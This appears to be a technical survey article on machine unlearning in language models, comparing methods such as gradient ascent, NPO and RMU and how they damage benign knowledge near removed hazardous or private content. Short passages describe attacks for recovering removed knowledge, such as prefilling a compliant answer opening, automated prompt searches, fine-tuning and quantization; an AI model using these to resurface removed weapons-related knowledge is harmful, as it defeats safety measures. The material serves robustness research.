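# Adversarial training and other defences for benign knowledge in language model unlearning

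## How unlearning works and why it damages benign knowledge

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on part of its data. Demand for unlearning in large language models, which write text by predicting one word fragment (a token) at a time, came first from privacy law. The European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA let people request the deletion of their data, and a model can repeat personal information from its training text. Copyrighted books raise the same problem. More recent work also tries to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers choose a forget set, the examples whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, examples used during unlearning to preserve the model's other behaviour.

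Unlearning usually removes more than the forget set. A model that has lost hazardous virology knowledge often gets worse at ordinary virology, and the crudest methods leave a model that cannot write a coherent sentence. This loss of benign knowledge is called collateral forgetting.

What a language model learns from one sentence is spread over billions of weights and mixed with everything else, as Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, so it can't be deleted like a row in a database. The clean solution is to train a new model on everything except the forget set. This retrained reference is the standard for what unlearning should achieve, but hardly anyone can afford to make it. Prenkaj and colleagues consider training a large model from scratch infeasible for any small or medium-sized laboratory, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative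 Preference Optimization*, describe retraining as often intractable. A developer would also have to find every passage that teaches the unwanted thing in a corpus of trillions of tokens, and Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, note how hard it is to work out what such corpora contain. Practical unlearning is therefore approximate. It starts from the finished model and trains it a little further on a different objective.

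### The objective and the methods that recur

Most methods minimise a sum of two terms, one for each set of examples:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for the text that follows it. $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set. The retain loss $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$. Most methods differ in the forget loss $\ell_f$. The coefficient $\lambda$ scales the retain term. Some papers put $\lambda$ in front of the forget term instead, so a large $\lambda$ means more forgetting rather than more protection.

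Four benchmarks supply most of the numbers in this field:

- TOFU consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10%. Since the authors exist nowhere else, repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set gives a cheap retrained reference.
- WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tests hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry with four-option questions. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 of them.
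- *MUSE* (2024) covers the removal of copyrighted text, namely Harry Potter books and BBC news articles, and includes questions that common knowledge alone should not be enough to answer.
- MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Researchers use it to check that the rest of the model's knowledge has survived.

The simplest method is gradient ascent. It drops the retain term ($\lambda = 0$) and sets $\ell_f = -\ell$, which gives

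$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Ordinary training raises the probability of each training text, and gradient ascent reverses that procedure on the forget set. Because a log-probability has no lower bound, making the unwanted answer less likely always lowers the loss, however unlikely it already is. Zhang and colleagues show in a toy classifier that the gradient does not shrink once the model has stopped predicting the unwanted label, so each further step moves the weights about as far as the one before. They call the result catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU, forgetting was best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern in when to stop. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on WMDP, where gradient ascent brings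 accuracy close to random guessing but substantially lowers MMLU scores on both models tested.

Gradient difference keeps the reversed loss on the forget set and restores the retain term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GD}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\ell] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell].$$

A common alternative replaces the retain loss with a KL retain term,

$$\mathcal{K}_{r}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

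where $\pi_0$ is the original model and the KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The retain loss rewards the correct continuation. The KL term rewards staying the same as before over all possible continuations, old mistakes included. Both are still standard baselines, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026).

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the news half of MUSE that show how much the retain side matters. Plain gradient ascent removed all measured knowledge of both the articles it was meant to remove and those it should have kept, scoring 0.0 on each. With a retain loss, the scores were 28.9 on removed articles and 34.2 on kept ones. With a KL term, they were 27.1 and 23.1. The retain term preserved some benign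 knowledge, but much of the unwanted knowledge also survived.

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow the collapse. Its forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. The gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied, example by example, by a weight

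$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_0^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, the two models give the same probabilities and $W = 1$. With $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to about 0.18 once the probability of an answer is a tenth of its original value, so NPO changes the model little on answers it has already mostly unlearned. As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple logistic model, the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

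NPO still needs a retain term. When researchers tested methods for removing 10% of TOFU, only NPO with a retain loss forgot meaningfully and kept most of the model's utility. They then varied the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 5. Utility rose throughout, as expected. Forgetting also improved up to a weight of about 2, then got worse. The researchers guess that the retain data preserve the general form of an answer, which lets the forget term act on the particular facts. If so, protecting benign behaviour does not always make forgetting worse.

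Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on activations, the vectors that each layer of the network passes to the next. Write $M_\theta(t)$ for the activation at one chosen layer on token $t$, and $M_0(t)$ for the same activation in the original model. RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\|M_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\|M_\theta(t)-M_0(t)\|_2^2\Big].$$

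Here $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, the constant $c$ scales it up, and $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\lambda$. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards $c\mathbf{u}$, a large, meaningless vector that the later layers cannot process properly, while the second keeps the activations on benign text close to their original values. Training changes only three layers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that a variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the length of the target vector from the size of the original activations.

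On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, where guessing gives 25%. MMLU fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. Three earlier methods on the same model left biosecurity accuracy at 43.8% or higher and lowered MMLU to between 40.7% and 51.2%. RMU was a large improvement, but its one-point loss on MMLU is an average over many subjects. Accuracy held up in college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the two subjects nearest to the removed material.

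The choice of retain data contributed a lot to this damage. Li and colleagues collected retain sets of benign biology and computing text, but used Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia text, because RMU worked better with it. Retain data close to the forget set tended to teach the model the unwanted knowledge again. They concede that RMU with Wikitext cannot precisely separate the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep. Retain data far from the forget set leave neighbouring subjects unprotected.

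### Why removing one thing disturbs another

Take one step of gradient ascent, of size $\eta$, on a forget example $f$. The weights move by $\eta\nabla\ell_f$. To a first approximation, the loss on some benign example $b$ then changes by

$$\Delta \ell_b \approx \eta\,\nabla\ell_b\cdot\nabla\ell_f .$$

The product on the right is positive when ordinary training on $f$ would also have improved the model on $b$, so the step does the most harm to whatever the forget set helped the model learn. Training on a paper about making a virus more transmissible also teaches the model how viruses enter cells, what the field's vocabulary means, and how to write English sentences. Reversing this training weakens all of that at once. For examples that have nothing in common with $f$, the product is near zero and performance drops little at first. Over many steps, the approximation becomes inaccurate and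 the model can lose unrelated abilities too, as happens in a collapse.

The retain term opposes the forget term, but only through the examples in the retain set and whatever shares their gradients. No retain set covers everything the model knows. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) keeps 400 benign TOFU items out of the unlearning procedure and tests on those, because nobody can go through all benign data. Both terms also change the same weights, and Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026) note in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* that the two terms' gradients often conflict. Wang and colleagues argue that updating every layer makes this worse, since some layers matter mostly for the unwanted behaviour and others mostly for what should be kept.

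RMU damages benign knowledge in a somewhat different way. Its target direction is random and ignores which features of an activation carry the hazardous content. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU mainly for this, because different kinds of knowledge occupy overlapping parts of the activation space. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, add that it matters where the activations end up. If unlearning sends them to a region that no benign text occupies, the later layers have never had to process activations from there, and a harmless prompt containing a few words from the removed field can produce activations in the same region. In their example, an RMU model correctly says that chlorophyll makes plants green, but produces gibberish when the same question follows a preface containing terms such as "biosecurity".

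Newer methods still cause this kind of damage. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) compares ten of them. The paper's own method does the least damage, but the resulting model still scores 2.7% to 9.4% lower than the original on the retain questions closest in meaning to the forget set.

### Four criteria for a defence

A defence against collateral forgetting must do well on four criteria, the most basic of which is forgetting. If the model still retains the content it was meant to forget, preserving benign knowledge doesn't show that the defence works. On WMDP, researchers look for accuracy near 25%, the level expected from random guessing. TOFU uses a stricter test that statistically compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference model. A model that outputs nonsense fails this test, because a model that had never read about an author would still answer in sentences.

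General utility is performance on broad tests, such as MMLU, that have no special connection to the removed content. Papers report this measure most often because it is easy to obtain.

Forget-adjacent utility is performance on benign questions whose prompt contains or resembles material from the removed domain. It needs its own score because, as the virology result shows, a steep fall in a couple of subjects barely moves an average over all of MMLU.

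The last criterion is resistance to reactivation, the return of removed content after a repair or after later training. RMU did well in an early test by Li and colleagues, who ran an automated search for prompts that would extract the hazardous answers. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps and failed on the unlearned one after 2,500, though they tried it on only one biosecurity and one cybersecurity question. They also acknowledged that RMU, which changes three layers, may hide knowledge more than it removes it. Later work supports this concern, since fine-tuning on data that do not contain the removed answers can bring them back. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) calls this effect benign relearning.

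Quantization, which companies often use to save memory by storing a model's weights at lower precision, can also restore knowledge that unlearning removed. On MUSE's news articles, Wang and colleagues found that unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the original knowledge of the removed articles at full precision, and about 54% after rounding to four bits. For gradient ascent with a retain loss, rounding raised the score on removed articles from 28.9 to 50.1 and the score on kept articles from 34.2 to 47.7, so it undid much of the forgetting and some of the collateral damage. This suggests that in this case both depended on the same small changes to the weights, which would make it harder to repair the damage without also restoring the removed knowledge.

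### Where the adversary acts

Adversarial training means training on the worst cases that a search procedure can find. In its general form it is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(\theta;x,\delta)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, an inner search finds the disturbance $\delta$ in an allowed set $\Delta$ that maximises the loss, and an outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that disturbance. Unlearning papers use the term for several such procedures, which protect different things depending on where $\delta$ is applied and whether the training example $x$ comes from the forget set or from benign data.

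An attacker can begin the model's answer with something like "Sure, here are the detailed instructions", and the model may continue from there. Zhong and colleagues search for such openings to pair with forget-set questions. They have another language model refine the openings until they draw out as much unwanted knowledge as possible, then train against the result. This makes the forgetting harder to bypass but does not directly help with benign questions, which they handle with a separate objective and separate data.

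Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the model's activations. While the model processes forget-set text, LAT adds to the activations a vector chosen to revive the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to suppress that behaviour anyway. Such an attack can reach states that no prompt the developers thought of would produce. But LAT, too, strengthens the forgetting rather than protecting benign knowledge. Ling and colleagues found that RMU-LAT, which combines LAT with RMU, scored 57.5% on plain MMLU, slightly above RMU's 56.4%. With a WMDP example placed before each MMLU question, RMU-LAT fell to 24.6% and RMU to 29.4%.

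The search can also act on the weights, with $\delta$ as a small shift in $\theta$ itself. The aim is to find a solution where the forgetting survives any such shift. Fine-tuning and quantization both change the weights, so this is a natural defence against reactivation. These methods are often called "sharpness-aware" because they avoid solutions where the loss rises steeply on all sides. Wang and colleagues use a related but weaker method that imitates the rounding error of quantization during training without searching for the worst case. They argue that a flatter solution can help benign knowledge as well as forgetting.

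Unlearning methods built to resist relearning can greatly reduce a model's general utility, but they don't have to. *SAUL* (2026), which proposes a sharpness-aware method, tuned several methods to about the same level of forgetting on WMDP and compared their MMLU scores. The original model scored 0.581. After unlearning, *SAUL*'s own method scored 0.542 and two others scored 0.540 and 0.535, but a method called Relearning-resilient scored only 0.414. The methods differ in too many respects for the comparison to show what caused the difference.

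A search over benign prompts has the opposite aim. It looks for knowledge holes, which are valid questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, and adds them to the training data with their correct answers. It is the only one of these procedures that directly targets collateral forgetting. However, the questions an unlearned model answers worst are likely to be close to the removed content, so training on them may restore some of it. Li and colleagues had the same difficulty with their biology retain set.

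## How damage near the removed content is measured

Besides averaging over many subjects, MMLU can miss collateral forgetting because its prompts rarely mix the removed field with other subjects. A standard prompt deals with one subject, and most contain nothing from the removed field. In real use, a nurse might paste in a paragraph about an outbreak and then ask for help with a dosage conversion. The outbreak paragraph affects how the model processes the request, so a model that breaks down on virology text after unlearning may also break down on the dosage question, a failure that single-subject questions would not trigger.

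Ling and colleagues found an extreme case in KUDA, which, like RMU, works on activations. Unlearning with KUDA lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 58.1% to 55.3%. When they replaced one wrong answer option in each question with a term related to the removed content, the score fell to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

### Forget-adjacent utility

Let $x$ be a benign question, $y$ its correct answer and $s(f,x,y)$ the score of model $f$, for example 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise. General utility is the average score on questions asked normally:

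$$U_{\mathrm{ret}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[s(f,x,y)\big].$$

Now let $c$ be a piece of text connected with the removed domain, and $T$ a rule for putting it into the prompt. Ling and colleagues define forget-adjacent utility as

$$U_{\mathrm{adj}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[s(f,T(x;c),y)\big],$$

and the gap as $\Delta_{\mathrm{adj}}=U_{\mathrm{ret}}-U_{\mathrm{adj}}$. The added text may change only the context. The question must stay the same, and its answer must neither convey the removed knowledge nor help anyone infer or retrieve it.

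A small gap between MMLU scores with and without a preceding WMDP question can be misleading. After gradient ascent, Zephyr scores 27.0% on MMLU and 25.6% when a WMDP question comes first. The gap is only 1.4 points because unlearning had already removed almost all of the model's ability to answer MMLU questions. A model that has forgotten nothing also has a small gap. NPO with a KL retain term scored 55.6% on the same test, almost as much as the original model, but it still answered 52.8% of WMDP questions correctly. The gap can therefore be interpreted only alongside the forgetting score, the MMLU score and the original model's result on the same prompts.

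### Three ways to bring the removed field into a prompt

Perturbed MMLU changes one wrong answer option, following a design from *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. In a question asking what a keloid is, the right answer is still a firm mass of scar tissue, but one wrong option is now "SARS-CoV-2".

Another test places a complete WMDP question, with its options and answer, before an MMLU question. In the published example, a question about telling natural epidemics from deliberate attacks comes before an abstract algebra problem, and only the answer to the algebra problem counts.

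Bio-MNCP uses pairs of prompts that differ in a short label. An accounting question about inventory valuation appears once under "general biology" and once under "biosecurity risk". Ling and colleagues report accuracy under the biosecurity label, and also a cue gap:

$$G_{\mathrm{cue}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_i\big[D(f,q_i^{-})-D(f,q_i^{+})\big].$$

Here $q_i^{-}$ is the prompt with the biosecurity label and $q_i^{+}$ is the one with the harmless label. $D$ is the distance of the model's raw scores (logits) for the letters A to D, after subtracting their mean, from the original model's scores. A positive gap means that unlearning has shifted the scores more under the biosecurity label. Because both prompts carry a label, the comparison separates the effect of the label's wording from the effect of adding any label.

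The chlorophyll example shows the failure in written answers. The RMU model fails when the question follows a note saying that the prompt appears in a biosecurity risk review covering dual-use biology and laboratory safety, and that no operational instructions are needed. Neither the question about plant pigment nor its answer would help anyone make a weapon, but the model writes "This is a saaaa". The gradient-ascent model produces only scattered punctuation even without the note, so testing it with the note adds no information.

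In a similar example, the researchers ask which blood cells carry oxygen. When the note comes before the question, the RMU model writes about a group of people involved in accidents in 2019. These two selected prompts have no harmless note for comparison, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it does or which words cause it.

### Results on two models

Ling and colleagues trained each method ten times with different random seeds, on Zephyr-7B and on the newer Qwen3-8B. The table gives their averages in percent, except for the cue gap.

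| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | Perturbed MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP item | Bio-MNCP, biosecurity label | Cue gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 0.000 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 20.8 | 0.072 |
| Gradient difference | 27.6 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 47.3 | 27.1 | 41.1 | 0.627 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 26.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 | 1.440 |
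| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2 | 50.7 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 64.1 | 0.000 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.8 | 26.1 | 36.2 | 31.7 | 26.2 | 23.0 | 0.093 |
| Gradient difference | 29.1 | 28.3 | 53.1 | 49.2 | 34.3 | 42.7 | 0.163 |
| RMU | 36.3 | 25.3 | 57.3 | 54.5 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 4.838 |

RMU lowers Zephyr's MMLU score by 1.6 points, and by 26.4 points when a WMDP item comes before the MMLU question. The longer prompt can't explain much of the larger drop, since the original model loses only 2.2 points when the WMDP item comes first. Random variation between training runs can't explain much of it either, since the standard deviation of RMU's score across the ten runs was 0.3 points on MMLU and 2.0 points after a WMDP item. Gradient difference was much less stable, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points on MMLU, so a single run is not a reliable measure of its effect.

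The original Zephyr scores slightly higher on perturbed MMLU than on ordinary MMLU, probably because an out-of-place option is easy to rule out. RMU's drop from 56.5% on ordinary MMLU to 52.6% on perturbed MMLU therefore understates the damage. On the perturbed questions, RMU scores 8.5 points lower than the original model.

On Qwen3, by contrast, RMU lowers the MMLU score by 15.6 points, so the ordinary test already shows much of the damage. The WMDP item lowers the score by another 12.8 points. How much damage MMLU misses evidently depends on the model as well as the method.

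The Bio-MNCP accuracies are less precise than they look. Nearly all of Ling and colleagues' published single-run scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test has about 64 pairs. If so, one question is worth 1.6 points, and RMU's loss on Zephyr is about two questions. Averaging over ten seeds doesn't help, because every run answers the same questions. The cue gap is more sensitive because it reflects shifts too small to change the chosen letter, but it is close to zero for gradient ascent, which does about equal damage under both labels.

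All of these results come from one paper, which tested models with seven or eight billion parameters and also proposes RA², a method designed to preserve forget-adjacent utility. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that long dialogues and retrieved documents may affect a model differently from short prefixes.

### What multiple choice misses

In these tests, a model answers by giving one of four letters a higher score than the others, which it can do without being able to write a sentence. Zephyr trained with gradient difference scores 47.3% on perturbed MMLU, but when Ling and colleagues had a model trained this way write out its answers to 500 of those questions, every output was empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. They also computed the log-probability of the complete correct answer, which averaged −3.5 for the original model, −8.3 for RMU and −673 for gradient difference.

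Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate damage. After a WMDP item, RMU chooses the right letter only slightly more often than chance. Its written answers, however, scored 18.1 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct text by the longest sequence of words that both share in the same order. The original model scored 27.9, so by this measure RMU kept about two thirds of the original performance. ROUGE-L is crude, and on perturbed MMLU the original model scores only 15.0, marginally below RMU. The check for broken output is also limited, and would probably have passed RMU's sentence about the accidents in 2019.

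### Two questions in one prompt

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that tests written answers to prompts combining a question about removed content with a benign one. One prompt asks what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised, then asks for the name of a kingdom in another fantasy series. They made such prompts for four unlearning benchmarks, including TOFU and WMDP. They scored how much of the original model's answer to the benign question, asked on its own, reappeared in the unlearned model's response to the combined prompt.

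On WMDP, the overlap for gradient ascent fell from 0.234 when the benign question was asked alone to 0.056 in a combined query. For NPO with a KL term, it fell from 0.196 to 0.032. Hu and colleagues conclude that popular methods preserve benign knowledge poorly when a query contains both a benign question and one about the removed content.

Their main results omit the original model's overlap on the combined queries, which is needed to interpret the drop. Ling and colleagues later reported it as 0.238 for WMDP, so less than a quarter of the wording reappears even without unlearning. This is partly because a model can phrase an answer in several ways. In one of BLUR's examples, the original model explains Euler's theorem differently when a question about norovirus comes first.

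Dividing by this baseline changes the result. Gradient ascent reaches 23% of the original model's overlap on benign questions alone and 24% on combined queries. RMU, which Ling and colleagues tested on the same queries, reaches 56% and 54%. By this calculation, adding the question about removed content did no further harm to either model. It did harm gradient difference, which fell from 33% to 9%, and NPO with a KL term, which fell from 20% to 14%. The comparison assumes that the two groups used the same set-up. RMU also looks far better here than it does on multiple-choice questions that follow a WMDP item, and the published results don't explain why.

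BLUR has its own version of perturbed MMLU, with a longer list of terms to insert. RMU's score fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while those of gradient ascent and NPO changed by less than two points. Hu and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent and NPO make the inserted terms improbable, so the model is less likely to choose a wrong option containing one. The test is therefore good at exposing RMU's weakness but may miss damage from methods that lower output probabilities. Gradient ascent still scored 57.8% on ordinary MMLU in this experiment, where the training was evidently milder than in Ling and colleagues' runs. However, its written answers to plain benign questions had little in common with the original model's.

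In some questions, the removed and benign parts are hard to separate. Hu and colleagues ask whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. This is an ordinary medical question, but it concerns a toxin that could be used as a weapon, so it isn't clear what an unlearned model should say. Combined queries avoid this difficulty by joining two questions that are easy to tell apart.

Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, score both halves of a mixed prompt. Using TOFU, they put a question about a removed author and one about a retained author into the same prompt, in both orders. The retain inclusion score (RIS) is the average quality of the answers about retained authors, and the forget inclusion score (FIS) is the same average for removed authors. The separability score is

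$$\mathrm{SEPS}=\max(\mathrm{RIS}-\mathrm{FIS},\,0).$$

The separability score equals 1 when the model answers every retained question correctly and reveals nothing about the removed authors. Good results on single questions did not predict good separability. One method, which trains the model towards uniform guessing on the forget set and adds a retain loss, was tested by removing 1% of TOFU. It scored 0.72 for utility and 0.97 for forgetting on single questions, but only 0.04 for separability. The highest separability score among the ten existing methods was 0.28.

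Models trained to suppress the old answer without learning a replacement tend to fail both questions when a removed author appears in the prompt. Models taught to write "I don't know" often answer the first question and refuse the second, even when both concern retained authors. Such a prompt contains nothing from the forget set, so this failure comes from the unfamiliar two-question format. A low separability score can therefore reflect poor handling of mixed content, poor handling of two questions, or both.

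Jeung and colleagues raised separability to 0.55 by training the "I don't know" method on mixed prompts, though its single-question scores were slightly lower than those of the strongest methods. The model still separated removed from retained questions fairly well in prompts with up to eight questions. This shows that a model can learn the format, but the separability score alone doesn't measure how much the model knows, because a model that answers everything and one that answers nothing both score about zero. TOFU also limits what the test can show about adjacent knowledge, because its removed and retained questions have the same form but are about different invented people.

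### Facts that the removed text shares with other sources

A newspaper and Wikipedia may report the same earthquake. If a developer removes the newspaper article, the model should lose the article's wording and any facts found only there, but should still know that the earthquake happened. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 120 invented professors described in five documents. Sixty appear in all five documents, each time in a different style, and each document also has twelve professors of its own. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all five documents, then tried to remove one. For the retrained reference, they trained a model on only the other four.

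The retrained reference scored 98.3 on questions about the shared professors, almost the same as the model trained on everything. All nine unlearning methods did much worse:

| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Shared facts | Facts only in the other documents | Average of six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
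| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient difference | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

RMU removed about a quarter of the shared knowledge, while the model's average on the general tests, which include MMLU, fell by only 1.5 points relative to the reference. It also left intact more than half of the knowledge it was meant to remove. Most methods removed a larger share of the shared facts than of the facts found only in the other documents, as one would expect if unlearning weakens a fact regardless of which documents the model learned it from.

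The absolute losses partly reflect when Jeung and colleagues stopped each method, which was after the first pass through the data in which its score on facts from the other documents fell below 70. Every method therefore had to do substantial damage before it was stopped, and some fell much further below 70 than others, so the table is a poor guide to which method is best. Comparing each model's results on shared facts with its results on general tests is more informative.

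*DUSK* tests adjacent knowledge directly, whereas the tests with biosecurity prefixes mostly use questions about unrelated subjects in an awkward context, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. *DUSK* also relies on a fixed list of questions about facts learned in a short fine-tuning run, so it can't detect knowledge holes in what the model learned during pretraining.

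## The case for retain data close to the removed content

A simple explanation for collateral forgetting is that the retain set lacks examples that would prevent it. If so, developers should worry less about the forget loss and more about which benign examples they train on.

When a step of unlearning on a forget example $f$ also lowers the loss on a retain example $r$, the earlier estimate of the change in loss on a benign example $b$ gains a second term:

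$$\Delta\ell_b \approx \eta\,\big(\nabla\ell_b\cdot\nabla\ell_f \;-\; \lambda\,\nabla\ell_b\cdot\nabla\ell_r\big).$$

The second product measures the protection. Training on a Wikipedia paragraph about a football club does almost nothing to protect the model's ability to answer a question about how viruses enter cells, while training on a passage of ordinary virology protects it much more.

The same formula explains why close retain data are risky. Setting $b=f$ gives $\eta(\|\nabla\ell_f\|^2-\lambda\nabla\ell_f\cdot\nabla\ell_r)$, so the more a retain example resembles the forget set, the more it works against forgetting, as Li and colleagues found with their biology text. Good retain data would have to overlap more with the benign neighbours than with the removed content.

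### Which neighbours lose most

"Close" can mean several things. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, compared three of them by removing knowledge of ten famous people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In their illustration, the person to forget is J. K. Rowling:

- Entity neighbours are people connected with her, such as Emma Watson. The two people's Wikipedia pages must link to each other.
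- Domain neighbours share her profession, such as Mark Twain.
- Syntactically similar neighbours are questions of the same form about someone unrelated. If the forget set asks when Rowling was born, a neighbour asks when Nelson Mandela was born.

To measure similarity of form, Chang and Lee replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and calculated

$$s(q_1,q_2)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Lev}(q_1',q_2')}{\max(|q_1'|,|q_2'|)},$$

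where $q_1'$ and $q_2'$ are the masked questions and $\mathrm{Lev}$ counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. A score of at least 0.75 counted as similar. Entity and domain questions had to score 0.4 or less against the forget set, which kept similarity of form out of those two groups.

Chang and Lee tested four methods without a retain term: gradient ascent, NPO, fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer a refusal to its old answer. A method that forgets more will usually do more damage, so they adjusted the learning rate and the length of training until every method scored between 0.65 and 0.75 for forgetting, compared with 0.300 for the original model. They measured benign performance with an average of four scores, covering word overlap, similarity to the model's earlier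 answer, the probability of the correct answer and factual agreement with it. The table shows the percentage of the original benign score that each method lost.

| Method | Entity neighbours | Domain neighbours | Syntactically similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| "I don't know" | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 |

Of the three groups, questions of the same form lost the most under every method, roughly 3 to 9 points more than the next-worst group. Questions that shared both the form and the profession or personal connection lost even more. But the differences between the three groups are small compared with the large losses they all had.

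It is less clear that sentence structure causes the difference, because questions like "When was X born?" share a kind of fact as well as wording. After Chang and Lee had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions, the similar group still lost 7 to 9 points more than the dissimilar one under gradient ascent and NPO, and 2 to 3 points more under the other two methods. So shared wording can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps unlearning Rowling's birth date weakens the model's ability to recall birth dates in general.

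Chang and Lee also wrote questions of the same form about companies, products, creative works and fictional characters. Under gradient ascent, scores on these questions fell by 79% to 84%, compared with 51% for questions about people. If closeness of topic mattered most, scores on the questions about people should have fallen further. This would be strong evidence against topic as the main cause, but the published scores for gradient ascent and NPO are identical in all four non-human categories, which looks like a copying error.

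The results on TOFU are also doubtful. Chang and Lee describe the same pattern there, but in their published scores, gradient ascent lowered performance by 35% on syntactically similar questions and 42% on domain neighbours, and DPO lowered it by 42% and 55%. Unless the column labels are swapped, the finding about form holds for one model and ten celebrities but not for TOFU's invented authors.

### Which retain set protects best

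Chang and Lee then used each group in turn as the retain set and tested on separate questions from all three. For syntactically similar questions, retain data of the same form preserved on average 14.7 percentage points more of the original score than the other two retain sets did. With a KL term in place of the retain loss, the advantage was 7.35 points. These averages hide large differences between methods. The original model scored 0.770 on the syntactically similar questions, and the unlearned models scored as follows:

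| Method, with a retain loss | Domain retain set | Entity retain set | Syntactically similar retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.239 | 0.287 | 0.535 |
| NPO | 0.409 | 0.371 | 0.374 |
| "I don't know" | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.373 | 0.407 | 0.474 |

Gradient ascent gained the most. Weaker forgetting explains little of the gain, since its forgetting score was nearly the same with syntactically similar retain data (0.657) as with entity data (0.667). NPO gained nothing. With domain retain data, gradient ascent did worse on these questions than with no retain data at all (0.375), perhaps because it needed harder training against the forget set to reach the same level of forgetting.

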